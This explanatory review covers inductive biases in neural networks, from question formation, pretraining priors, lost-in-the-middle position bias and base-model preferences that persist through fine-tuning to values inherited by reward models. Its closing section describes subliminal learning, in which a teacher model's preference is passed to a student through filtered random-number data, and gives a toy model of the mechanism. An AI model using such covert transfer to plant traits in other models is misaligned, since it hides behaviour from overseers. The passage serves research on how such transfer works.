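These results change what the original test can show. The training questions were ambiguous, but the copied statements in the same training set contained evidence about how English sentences work. Much of the preference is therefore a prior inherited from the data, learned from the statements and applied to the questions.

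The sequence-to-sequence networks also received centre-embedded statements, but still mostly followed the linear rule. The training objective may explain the difference. A sequence-to-sequence network can copy a statement word by word from its input without using any grammar. A network trained on language modelling must also predict the statement the first time it appears, when there is nothing to copy. If so, neither the centre-embedded statements nor the language-modelling objective is enough on its own to steer a network away from the linear rule.

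### Preferences left by earlier training

Networks pretrained on ordinary text can start fine-tuning with a preference for the hierarchical rule. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four pretrained sequence-to-sequence transformers on ambiguous questions. On the test questions, T5, BART and mT5 moved the main auxiliary 87%, 96% and 99% of the time. The fourth, mBART, averaged 59% but exceeded 90% at times during fine-tuning. A small transformer and an LSTM trained from scratch scored 7% and 11%.

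The pretrained models were also much larger than the ones trained from scratch, so their size could have caused the preference. Mueller and colleagues checked this by replacing the pretrained weights with random ones and training the same architectures on the questions for up to 500 epochs. At their best, these networks moved the main auxiliary in 40% to 50% of English questions and followed neither rule consistently, so the preference came from pretraining.

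Mueller and colleagues then looked for direct evidence of the hierarchical rule in mT5's pretraining text. Among 118 million English sentences, they found 13 statements that contained at least two auxiliaries and appeared next to the matching question. All 13 were consistent with both rules. They estimated from the frequency of relative clauses on subjects that all of mT5's English training text contained about two pairs that could distinguish the rules.

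This estimate counts only questions that appear beside the matching statement. A question such as "Has the dog that hasn't barked eaten?" can teach the correct pattern without that statement, and Mueller and colleagues accept that the training data probably contained such structures. Their search makes it unlikely that the models memorised the transformation from examples, but the models may still have learned what well-formed questions look like.

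Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested which features of earlier data help. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, they trained transformers on artificial languages before training them on English web text. Most of these languages consisted of brackets. In one, the brackets nest, as in ([{}]). In another, they can cross, as in ([{])}, as long as each one eventually closes. A third language repeats a sequence, as in 123123.

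The crossing brackets helped most. A model with 160 million parameters predicted English better after 500 steps of preparation on them than after 500 steps on additional English. Preparation on random strings made its predictions worse than no preparation. Preparation on any of the artificial languages also improved the models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which the additional English did not. With the crossing brackets, a model with a billion parameters needed 33% less training text to predict English as accurately.

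The benefit depended on how long the model first trained on brackets, and too many steps made it learn English worse afterward. Hu and colleagues argue that the benefit also depends on the architecture. They think an artificial language helps if its symbols depend on one another hierarchically, as words do, and if transformers can learn its rule in a form that works for longer strings. The repetition language meets neither condition, and training on it did not improve the prediction of English.

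### A prior written into starting weights

Researchers can also search directly for starting weights that encode a particular preference. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) began with a Bayesian model that assigns a prior probability to every formal language. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, for example the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model assigns high probability to languages with short definitions.

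They drew many languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning, a method of training a network to learn quickly. In each round, a copy of an LSTM learned one language from a few strings and was then tested on other strings from that language. The program adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would have done better on the test. After thousands of rounds, the starting weights were suited to learning languages that were probable under the prior.

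McCoy and Griffiths tested the meta-learned network on 56 formal languages left out of meta-learning. It came close to the Bayesian model, whereas an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to perform equally well. The learned starting weights also helped with English when data were scarce. On one thirty-second of a collection of parents' speech to children, a small network with these weights had a perplexity of 51.2, against 57.4 for an ordinary one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.) With a larger network and all 8.5 million words, the figures were 19.67 and 19.75.

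Whether the starting weights contain a prior in the Bayesian sense is in dispute. A Bayesian learner that looks for the most probable hypothesis h minimises

−log P(D|h) − log P(h)

The second term, which contains the prior, applies however long the search lasts. McCoy and Griffiths's network minimises only the first term, and the learned preference determines only where it starts. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues argue that the network's success therefore depends on stopping training early. The original networks trained on each language for 6 to 15 epochs. When Well and colleagues trained one of them for about 55, it increasingly overfitted, most clearly on languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

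They also question the original score, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings of a language. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 As, the network had a perfect score, but it correctly predicted where a string ends only for strings with up to 38 As. The Bayesian model had learned the exact rule, which holds for any number of As. An LSTM can represent this rule, so the architecture did not prevent the network from learning it.

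The criticism is convincing about how durable and exact the preference is, but the original comparison still stands. Two networks with the same architecture and later training learned at very different speeds because they started from different weights.

### Four architectures with learned starting weights

If starting weights can encode a preference, different architectures might be able to encode the same one. Bencomo and colleagues tested this by meta-training 430 models of four types: multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. The three tasks were learning a concept such as "red and small" from a few labelled objects, recognising handwritten characters from five examples of each, and doing arithmetic with remainders.

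Their method learned the starting weights θ and also a separate step size for every weight, collected in α. For each new task the network took a single step,

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

where L is the loss on the task's examples and ⊙ multiplies each component of the gradient by its own step size. Meta-learning chose θ and α so that θ′ would do well on further examples from the same task. The comparison networks started from random weights and trained for up to 200 ordinary steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, with five labelled objects for each concept, shown as images.

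| Architecture | Concepts, random start | Concepts, learned start | Characters, random start | Characters, learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.5 | 82.3 | 28.5 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 71.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 94.9 |
| LSTM | 71.5 | 84.9 | 8.3 | 26.0 |
| Transformer | 71.6 | 85.8 | 11.9 | 89.6 |

For concepts, the gap between the best and worst architecture fell from 8.2 points to 3.5, and with 15 labelled objects it was less than one point. For characters, the convolutional network's lead over the transformer fell from 62 points to 5, but its lead over the LSTM grew from 65 points to 69. Learned starting weights can therefore make up for some differences in architecture but not all. Because the method also learned step sizes, which belong to the training procedure, the starting weights may not account for all of the narrowing.

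Architecture mattered more when the meta-learning tasks were less varied. After meta-learning on only ancient alphabets, the transformer's accuracy on new characters fell to 55.4%, while the convolutional network still reached 89.8%. The convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images apply to any alphabet, but the transformer had to learn suitable assumptions from the alphabets it was trained on.

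In the arithmetic task, a network received examples of numbers below 100 with their remainders after division by some m, and had to predict the remainders of the other numbers. Networks trained on odd values of m did fairly well on even ones. But all four architectures failed outside the training range, when they were trained on values from 1 to 20 and tested on values from 21 to 40. With 20 examples shown as images, the average squared error was below 0.3 for the training values and between 62 and 89 for the new ones.

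On the new values, the learned starting weights were worse than random ones. Given 100 examples and a single step, the LSTM had an error of 92 from its learned start and 51 from a random start, and the other three architectures also did worse from the learned start. Plots of one LSTM show that its output resembled the curves it had been trained on, although the examples clearly indicated a different curve. More steps might have corrected this, since the networks with learned starts took only one.

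A preference in the starting weights is therefore a prior learned from earlier data, but during later training it behaves like a built-in one. It is there before the new data arrive, and it determines which rule the network learns when those data fit more than one. Researchers who change only the later data cannot tell it apart from an effect of the architecture. The same problem arises with assistants fine-tuned from base models. Randomising the weights, as Mueller and colleagues did, separates the two by removing what the network learned earlier while keeping its architecture.

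### Languages altered to be unnatural

Another way to look for a human-like bias is to compare how well networks learn natural and unnatural languages. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) altered English text to create languages unlike any that people speak, then trained GPT-2 from scratch several times on each. GPT-2 had more difficulty with the altered languages than with English. This result may reflect a preference for natural languages that transformers share with humans, but it could also have other causes.

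Some alterations can make text less predictable for any learner. Randomly shuffling the words of each sentence, for example, adds information that no network can predict. Five different words have 120 possible orders, so shuffling adds at most log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, to each five-word sentence. A higher error on shuffled text therefore does not indicate a bias.

Reversible alterations are a better test. If every sentence is reversed, each has exactly the same probability as its original, so a perfect predictor would have the same total error on both versions. Any extra difficulty in predicting the reversed version must come from the network or its training, but this bias need not be human-like. A network that relies mainly on nearby words will struggle with any alteration that moves related words apart, whether or not some human language also separates them.

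Two further comparisons could help show whether the networks' difficulty comes from a human-like bias or from a reliance on nearby words. The first would use natural languages that place related words far apart, as German does when it puts a main verb at the end of a sentence. A network with a human-like bias should still learn these languages easily. The second would use an artificial language that keeps related words close together but follows a rule that no human language uses. If networks learned it as easily as English, a reliance on nearby words would better explain their difficulty with the other altered languages. Researchers would also need to vary the architecture and the original language, since Kallini and colleagues used only GPT-2 and English.

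## Attention to the start and end of a text in language models

Many language models use the beginning and end of a long input well and do worst with information in the middle, as Liu, Lin and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). A model that relies mainly on nearby words should make the best use of the end. The researchers gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the start or the end, so plotting accuracy against position gives a U-shaped curve. For GPT-3.5, the difference exceeded 20 points. The researchers also had models look up entries in a long list. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) notes that none of the models Liu, Lin and colleagues examined used all positions equally well in either task.

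Language models' attention to the start and end of a text could come from the way transformers handle word order. It could also come from training text, if openings and recent words are usually the most useful parts to remember.

### How far models of 2026 still show it

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models and 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Most models still had a U-shaped curve, although "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, performed more evenly across positions. The researchers used 500 questions, so a 2-point gap could be partly due to chance. They also picked the other 19 documents at random, which probably made the relevant one easy to spot.

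The gap can depend on the language. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it was 2.1 points in English and 6.3 in Arabic. The architecture is the same in both cases, so it alone cannot explain the difference. The model may have been trained on less Arabic text, or the Arabic documents may have taken up more tokens.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Three of four newer models scored at most 4 points lower in the middle than at the end at this length, and the fourth scored 32 points lower. When the surrounding text consisted of unanswered questions, all four scored between 16 and 56 points lower in the middle, depending on the model and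 the length.

The surrounding text also contributed to these losses. When ordinary prose surrounded the problem, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better in the middle than at the end. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% of those at the end. The models may therefore have processed the middle but answered the wrong question. Each condition had only 50 problems.

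Some tests don't give a U-shaped curve. *HELMET* (2024), which used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, reports that models generally did best with text near the end of the input and often did better with the middle than with the start. In *MGAL* (2026), most models were best at filling in a missing sentence when it came from the middle of a document, though on tasks with words and paragraphs they did best at the ends.

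### Why stacked layers favour early tokens

A language model learns to predict the next token, so it must not see that token in advance. Designers therefore add a causal mask to self-attention, setting the weight on all later tokens to zero. If zᵢⱼ is the score that token i gives to token j, the attention weight is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ≤ᵢ exp(zᵢₖ) for j ≤ i, and 0 for j > i

The first token can attend only to itself, while the last can attend to the whole text. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out the effect of this asymmetry across many layers.

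Take three tokens, and let each divide its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the first token's vector contains only itself, the second's is half first token and half second, and the third's contains a third of each. In the next layer, the third token again mixes three vectors equally, but two of them now contain earlier tokens as well. The first token's share of the result is

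1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18

The second token's share is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18, and the third's is 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18. The first token's share has grown from 33% to 61%, although no layer gives it extra weight. Its share grows because it reaches the third token both directly and through the second.

Wu and colleagues proved that the attention need not be equal. Suppose every permitted weight is at least ε. Then after t further layers, the share of any token j other than the first is at most

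C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C is a constant below 1. The bound shrinks towards zero as layers accumulate, so the first token eventually takes everything. A positive ε exists because an exponential is never zero and the theorem assumes that the scores stay within fixed limits.

Position encodings can instead favour nearby tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty m(i − j) from the attention score between a token at position i and an earlier token at position j, where m sets the penalty's strength, so distant tokens receive less attention. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position. Under the conditions that Wu and colleagues analyse, RoPE also favours nearby tokens, but much more weakly.

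With ALiBi, the influence of a token x places back after t + 1 layers is roughly proportional to

[(t + x)! / (t! x!)] × e^(−mx)

The first factor counts the routes by which information can travel that distance, and the second is the accumulated penalty. Their product is largest at about x = t/(eᵐ − 1). With m = 0.5, the peak lies about 15 tokens back when t is 10 and 31 tokens back when t is 20. With m = 1 and t = 20, it lies about 12 tokens back. The peak therefore moves to earlier tokens as layers are added and to more recent ones as the penalty grows.

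This formula has only one peak, so it can't produce a U-shaped curve. Wu and colleagues' theory also leaves out residual connections, which let each token keep part of its own vector.

### Transformers before training

Residual connections change the three-token example considerably. Suppose each layer makes a token's new vector from half its old vector and half the result of equal attention. The table shows what the third token's vector then contains.

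| Layers | Attention only: first, second, third token | With residual connections: first, second, third token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |

With residual connections, the middle token has the smallest share after two and three layers. The example uses no training data or position encoding.

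Real untrained transformers behave similarly, because random weights give attention scores near zero and therefore nearly equal attention. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) measured how strongly the vector at the last position of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B responds to a small change in each of 2,048 input tokens. The response was strong for tokens at the start and end and weak for those in the middle. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, and untrained GPT-2 models showed the same pattern.

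This is good evidence that the architecture favours early tokens even before training. It is weaker evidence about the end of the text, because the rise there is limited to the last token. Up to that token, the value of Chowdhury's formula falls steadily. The last token of a prompt usually belongs to the question or instruction, so this spike cannot explain why models make good use of the last document. In the trained Qwen2-0.5B, the rise covered the final 10% to 15% of the text. Training must have widened it, perhaps with the help of RoPE, which can affect attention once the scores are no longer random.

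Training also deepened the valley, increasing the ratio of the strongest response to the weakest from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training does not overcome the network's initial preference, partly because the middle tokens receive weaker learning signals. But the figures would also fit a model that learned from its training text that the middle matters less.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the influence of each position in trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. For models with ALiBi, they removed everything that depends on the words and kept the mask, the distance penalty and the balance between attention and residual connections in each layer. For models with RoPE, they had to keep averages of the learned attention. The average error was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for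 a calculation without residual connections.

The ALiBi predictions show that a profile can follow almost entirely from the design. But they relied on a balance between attention and residual connections that was measured in the trained models, so training still contributed something. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that scrambling the words of a text hardly changed the profile. This rules out the meaning of that text as the cause, but the model could still have learned the profile from its training data.

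Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. measured how much tokens influence a model's output, not whether the model finds an answer. A token can strongly influence the output without helping to make it correct, and Herasimchyk et al. leave the connection between influence and retrieval failures for future work.

### What text and tasks reward

According to the usual explanation, as summarised in *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), language models favour the start of a text because of the causal mask and the end because of training data and next-token prediction. The most recent words often best predict the next one, and in news articles and emails, recently mentioned things are more likely to come up again. Writers may also put important information at the start and end, but Wu and colleagues caution that the positional regularities of natural language remain unclear.

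Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, tested whether the demands of a task can create the curve. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven items.

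Models trained to recall whole lists recalled nearly every item but tended to begin with the first. Models trained to recall the last few items were best at recalling recent ones. When the researchers combined the tasks, the GPT-2 models recalled items at the start and end of the list more accurately than those in the middle, giving a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model still recalled almost every item, but it began its answers from either end of the list.

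The preference for the end clearly depended on the training task. The preference for the start is harder to attribute to data, because the whole-list task required every item equally often and accepted any order. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other architectures on the same task. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right, also started with the first item, whereas T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, started anywhere in the list. This suggests that reading order matters, although the networks differ in other ways.

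Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the causal mask by training small attention networks on eight labelled items followed by a query. The network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. The matching item was equally likely to be in any position, so the data gave no reason to favour one. With the mask, the networks still favoured the start. Adding layers strengthened this tendency and position encodings weakened it, but no U-shaped curve appeared.

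They then changed the data so that the answer always belonged to the first or last item. Networks with position encodings did well at both ends and worse in the middle, while networks with the mask alone learned to favour only the start. The preference for the end therefore came from an interaction between the data and the architecture, since it required both biased data and a position encoding. When the answer always belonged to a middle item, networks with encodings learned to favour the middle instead, so the mask does not determine the final preference.

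These experiments show what can cause the curve but do not measure how much each cause contributes in a large language model. The mask also cannot be the only source of a preference for the start. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In or Learned from Data?* (2026) examines pretrained models before they are fine-tuned for document search. Encoder models, which normally have no causal mask, leaned mildly towards the start of a text, while decoder models, which normally have one, leaned towards the end. These leanings may come from pretraining or from the way each model condenses a text into a single vector. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports a preference for both ends in Mamba, a language model without attention, so the argument about stacked attention does not apply to it.

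To help separate the effects of the training data from those of the architecture, researchers could train one transformer on ordinary documents and another on the same documents with their sections in random order, so that openings and endings no longer had a special role. If the second model favoured the start of a text just as much, the regular structure of documents would not be the reason. The second model might well still favour recent words, because shuffling sections leaves the order of words within them intact.

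### Removed by training or only masked

Further training can greatly reduce the loss of information from the middle of a text without any change to the architecture. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes additional training for Mistral-7B on questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each answer depended on one or more passages of about 128 tokens, and the training was meant to teach the model that any position can hold crucial information. The resulting model, FILM-7B, lost much less information from the middle. If the architecture had imposed a preference for the start and end on the model's answers, that preference should have survived the change of data.

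The underlying preference may still be there. A model could learn to give the relevant passage enough attention to outweigh the network's bias towards other positions, but fail when the passage is harder to recognise. The newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested fit this description, since they performed well when the surrounding text contained solved problems but not when it contained unanswered questions. This doesn't prove that the preference remains, because confusion about which question to answer would have the same effect.

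Thinking models may also avoid this weakness by copying the relevant passage into their reasoning, which puts a second copy near the end of the text, where they use it well. Such a copy can help a great deal in shorter inputs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, the second copy fully restored accuracy in only two of the four older models tested. Copying compensates for the positional preference but does not remove it.

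Measuring the influence of each position in Mistral-7B and FILM-7B, as Chowdhury did for Qwen2-0.5B, would help show whether the extra training removed the preference for the start and end of a text or only masked it. If the dip in influence in the middle were much shallower in FILM-7B, the training would have changed the preference itself. If the dip were as deep as before and only the relevant passages stood out from it, the training would have taught the model to work around the preference. Chowdhury's measurements cover only ordinary pretraining, and the paper leaves open the effect of training aimed at the middle.

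## Preferences that language models keep through fine-tuning

Further training can change the judgements and values a language model expresses and how it uses a long text. But two models given the same further training often still differ. Researchers have traced some of these differences to the base models, which may differ because of their pretraining text or because of their design.

The usual tests are hard to run on large language models. A data swap would mean repeating the pretraining, which *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) calls "costly and unrealistic". Many developers also keep their training text secret, so outsiders do not know which regularities they would have to change. Comparing existing models cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma also differ in training text, size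 and training procedure. An untrained control is easy to run but reveals little about values, because a network with random weights cannot give meaningful answers to questions. Most researchers therefore take the base models as they are and vary the fine-tuning, which takes less compute.

### Fine-tuning and reward models

Fine-tuning a base model into an assistant usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to instructions. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer better than the other.

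One way to use these pairs is to train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single score, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Developers normally start from the weights of an existing language model and train it to give the better answer a higher score. The usual objective assumes that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

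A score difference of 2 therefore corresponds to a probability of 88%. The developers then train the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as. In theory, the best solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(β·r(x, y))

where π_base(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and β sets how much the scores count. Suppose the original model answers a question with "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 20% of the time, and the reward model scores "Freedom" one point higher. If β is 1, the odds in favour of "Love" fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, but "Love" is still the more likely answer.

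The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior. A preference from pretraining can enter it twice, once through π_base and once through r, because the reward model also began as a language model.

### Exchanging fine-tuning data between base models

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model's cognitive biases come from its base model or its fine-tuning data. They measured 32 biases by comparing the model's answers to pairs of prompts. In a test of anchoring, for example, one prompt asks what share of some equipment to allocate to a project, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Each bias has a score from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model leans the way people usually do.

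The researchers used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data and recipes are public. To see how much chance matters, they first fine-tuned each model three times on the same data with different random seeds. Some scores varied a lot between seeds, such as OLMo's scores for status quo bias, which were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Averages over the three seeds were more informative, and their correlation with the original assistants' scores was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

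They then swapped the fine-tuning data, a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned each base model separately on Tulu-2, the dialogues originally used for OLMo, and on Flan, the collection of language tasks originally used for T5. Using three seeds for each combination gave 12 models.

Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. On average, models built on different base models were 12% further apart than models built on the same one, while models with different fine-tuning data were only 4% further apart than models with the same data. The base model therefore had more influence than the fine-tuning data, though models that shared a base model still differed considerably.

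The biases differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. The table gives mean scores over three seeds for two of them. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, measured here on logically valid arguments. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one owns it.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
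|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

The direction of belief bias after fine-tuning clearly depended on the base model. The bias was negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs. Before fine-tuning, neither base model had a significant belief bias (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), so testing only the base models would have missed this difference. An untrained control similarly misses the effects of an architecture that acts only through learning.

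The fine-tuning data made a large difference to the endowment effect in OLMo. In T5, results varied too much between random seeds to tell whether it did. The training method may matter as well. Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The original OLMo assistant, whose developers trained all its weights on Tulu-2, scored −0.01, while the LoRA version scored −0.55.

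Six assistants that other developers had built by fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by base model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found something similar for politeness. They had models choose what a speaker would say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They tested every combination of two base models, two preference data sets and two training algorithms. The estimated weights changed most in the first quarter of training, but the choice of base model seemed to have a more lasting effect than the data or the algorithm.

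### Love and freedom in reward models

A reward model's values also depend on the language model it started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten public reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used a dictionary from psychology that lists words for agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family).

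Reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The difference is relative, since both families gave communion words high scores. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

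The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, both after instruction tuning and before it. To compare two language models over their whole shared vocabulary, Christian and colleagues gave each token the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps very rare answers from dominating. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.35, while one with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.00004 scores almost nothing, although the ratio is the same. In one comparison, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

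These public reward models had different training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, more data made the final gap smaller, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it.

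This suggests that the inherited preference acts like a prior that enough evidence can outweigh, but the amount needed varies. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with the Llama one. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

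### The missing training run

These experiments show at which stage of training a difference arises. If two reward models are trained in the same way on the same preference data and still disagree, the difference may come from their architectures or their pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that their two base models have different architectures. "Pretraining" in the titles of both papers therefore refers to a stage of training, not specifically to the pretraining data.

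Researchers would also have to swap the pretraining text to tell learned priors apart from architectural ones. The table shows what is known about belief bias after fine-tuning on Tulu-2.

| | OLMo's pretraining text | T5's pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo's architecture | −0.20 | not tested |
| T5's architecture | not tested | 0.08 |

The most useful extra run would pretrain OLMo's architecture on T5's text, using OLMo's training procedure, and then fine-tune it on Tulu-2. A score near 0.08 would mean that the text accounts for the difference, at least in this architecture. A score near −0.20 would point to the architecture or the training procedure, because T5 learned to fill in missing text while OLMo learned to predict the next token. Pretraining T5's architecture on OLMo's text would show whether the effect of the text depends on the architecture. Each run would need several seeds,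 because fine-tuning alone can change a score by more than the gap in the table.

Some of the necessary models already exist at a small scale. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used DataDecide, a public collection that includes OLMo models with a billion parameters pretrained on different collections of text. Building reward models from these with identical preference data would show whether pretraining text alone can make one model favour "Love" and another "Freedom". It would not explain the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it would show whether pretraining text is a plausible explanation.

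### Preferences that appear during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also give a model preferences that its base model does not show. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared assistants with people on realistic moral dilemmas. The assistants preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

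*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. The Centaur result shows that not every kind of fine-tuning produces these biases. The comparison does not show whether the content of the chatbot data or the training method was responsible. It also covers only one family of base models, and the results for belief bias show that a base model can influence a preference that becomes visible only later.

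Some of the lean towards "no" may come from the word itself, or from its often being the second option, rather than from a moral verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects by varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and the labels of the answers. Across ten recent models and 20 dilemmas, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. By contrast, several of the newest models seemed consistent when the question was reversed, but this concealed a bias towards one verdict.

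Fine-tuning data can strongly affect the opinions a model expresses on political topics. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two data sets, WildChat and Alpaca, and tracked whether their answers supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers, while Alpaca consists of artificial tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from a small Llama model by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point and the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points.

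Preference optimisation usually changed these stances less, though one algorithm raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers tend to express similar views. When they made pairs of answers with clearly opposed views, preference optimisation did change the models' stances.

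These results seem to conflict with those of Itzhak and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. WildChat contains many examples of how to answer a question about a disputed topic, while Tulu-2 and Flan probably contain few examples that bear on the endowment effect or belief bias. Fine-tuning data may therefore determine a model's behavior on the questions they cover, while the base model determines the rest, much as the learner determines which rule it adopts when the training set is ambiguous. One could test this by fine-tuning two base models on data with varying numbers of examples about a single cognitive bias and measuring how many it takes before both models respond alike.

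### Preferences carried by unrelated data

Fine-tuning can change a model's preference even when the data contain no reference to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it names cats as its favourite animal more often when asked than it did before fine-tuning.

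Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from independently initialised models. Their explanation is that the same weights affect both numbers and animals. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. Let both models start at weights θ₀, let the teacher's preference move it to θ₀ + Δ, and let training on the teacher's output move the student by δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

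‖δ‖² − 2δ·Δ

If δ·Δ is positive and the step is small, the student moves closer to the teacher. For a student with the same starting weights, δ·Δ is generally positive, because the teacher's numbers differ from the student's only because of Δ. A student with different starting weights also has to correct differences unrelated to the preference.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows the consequence. Its output for numbers is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. The teacher starts at (0, 0). Learning to like cats moves it to (1, 0), which also raises its number output from 0 to 1. Two students then train only on that number output. Gradient descent changes each student's two weights equally because they contribute equally to the output.

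| Student's starting weights | Weights after training | Change in liking for cats |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), same as the teacher | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 |
| (3, −1) | (2.5, −1.5) | −0.5 |

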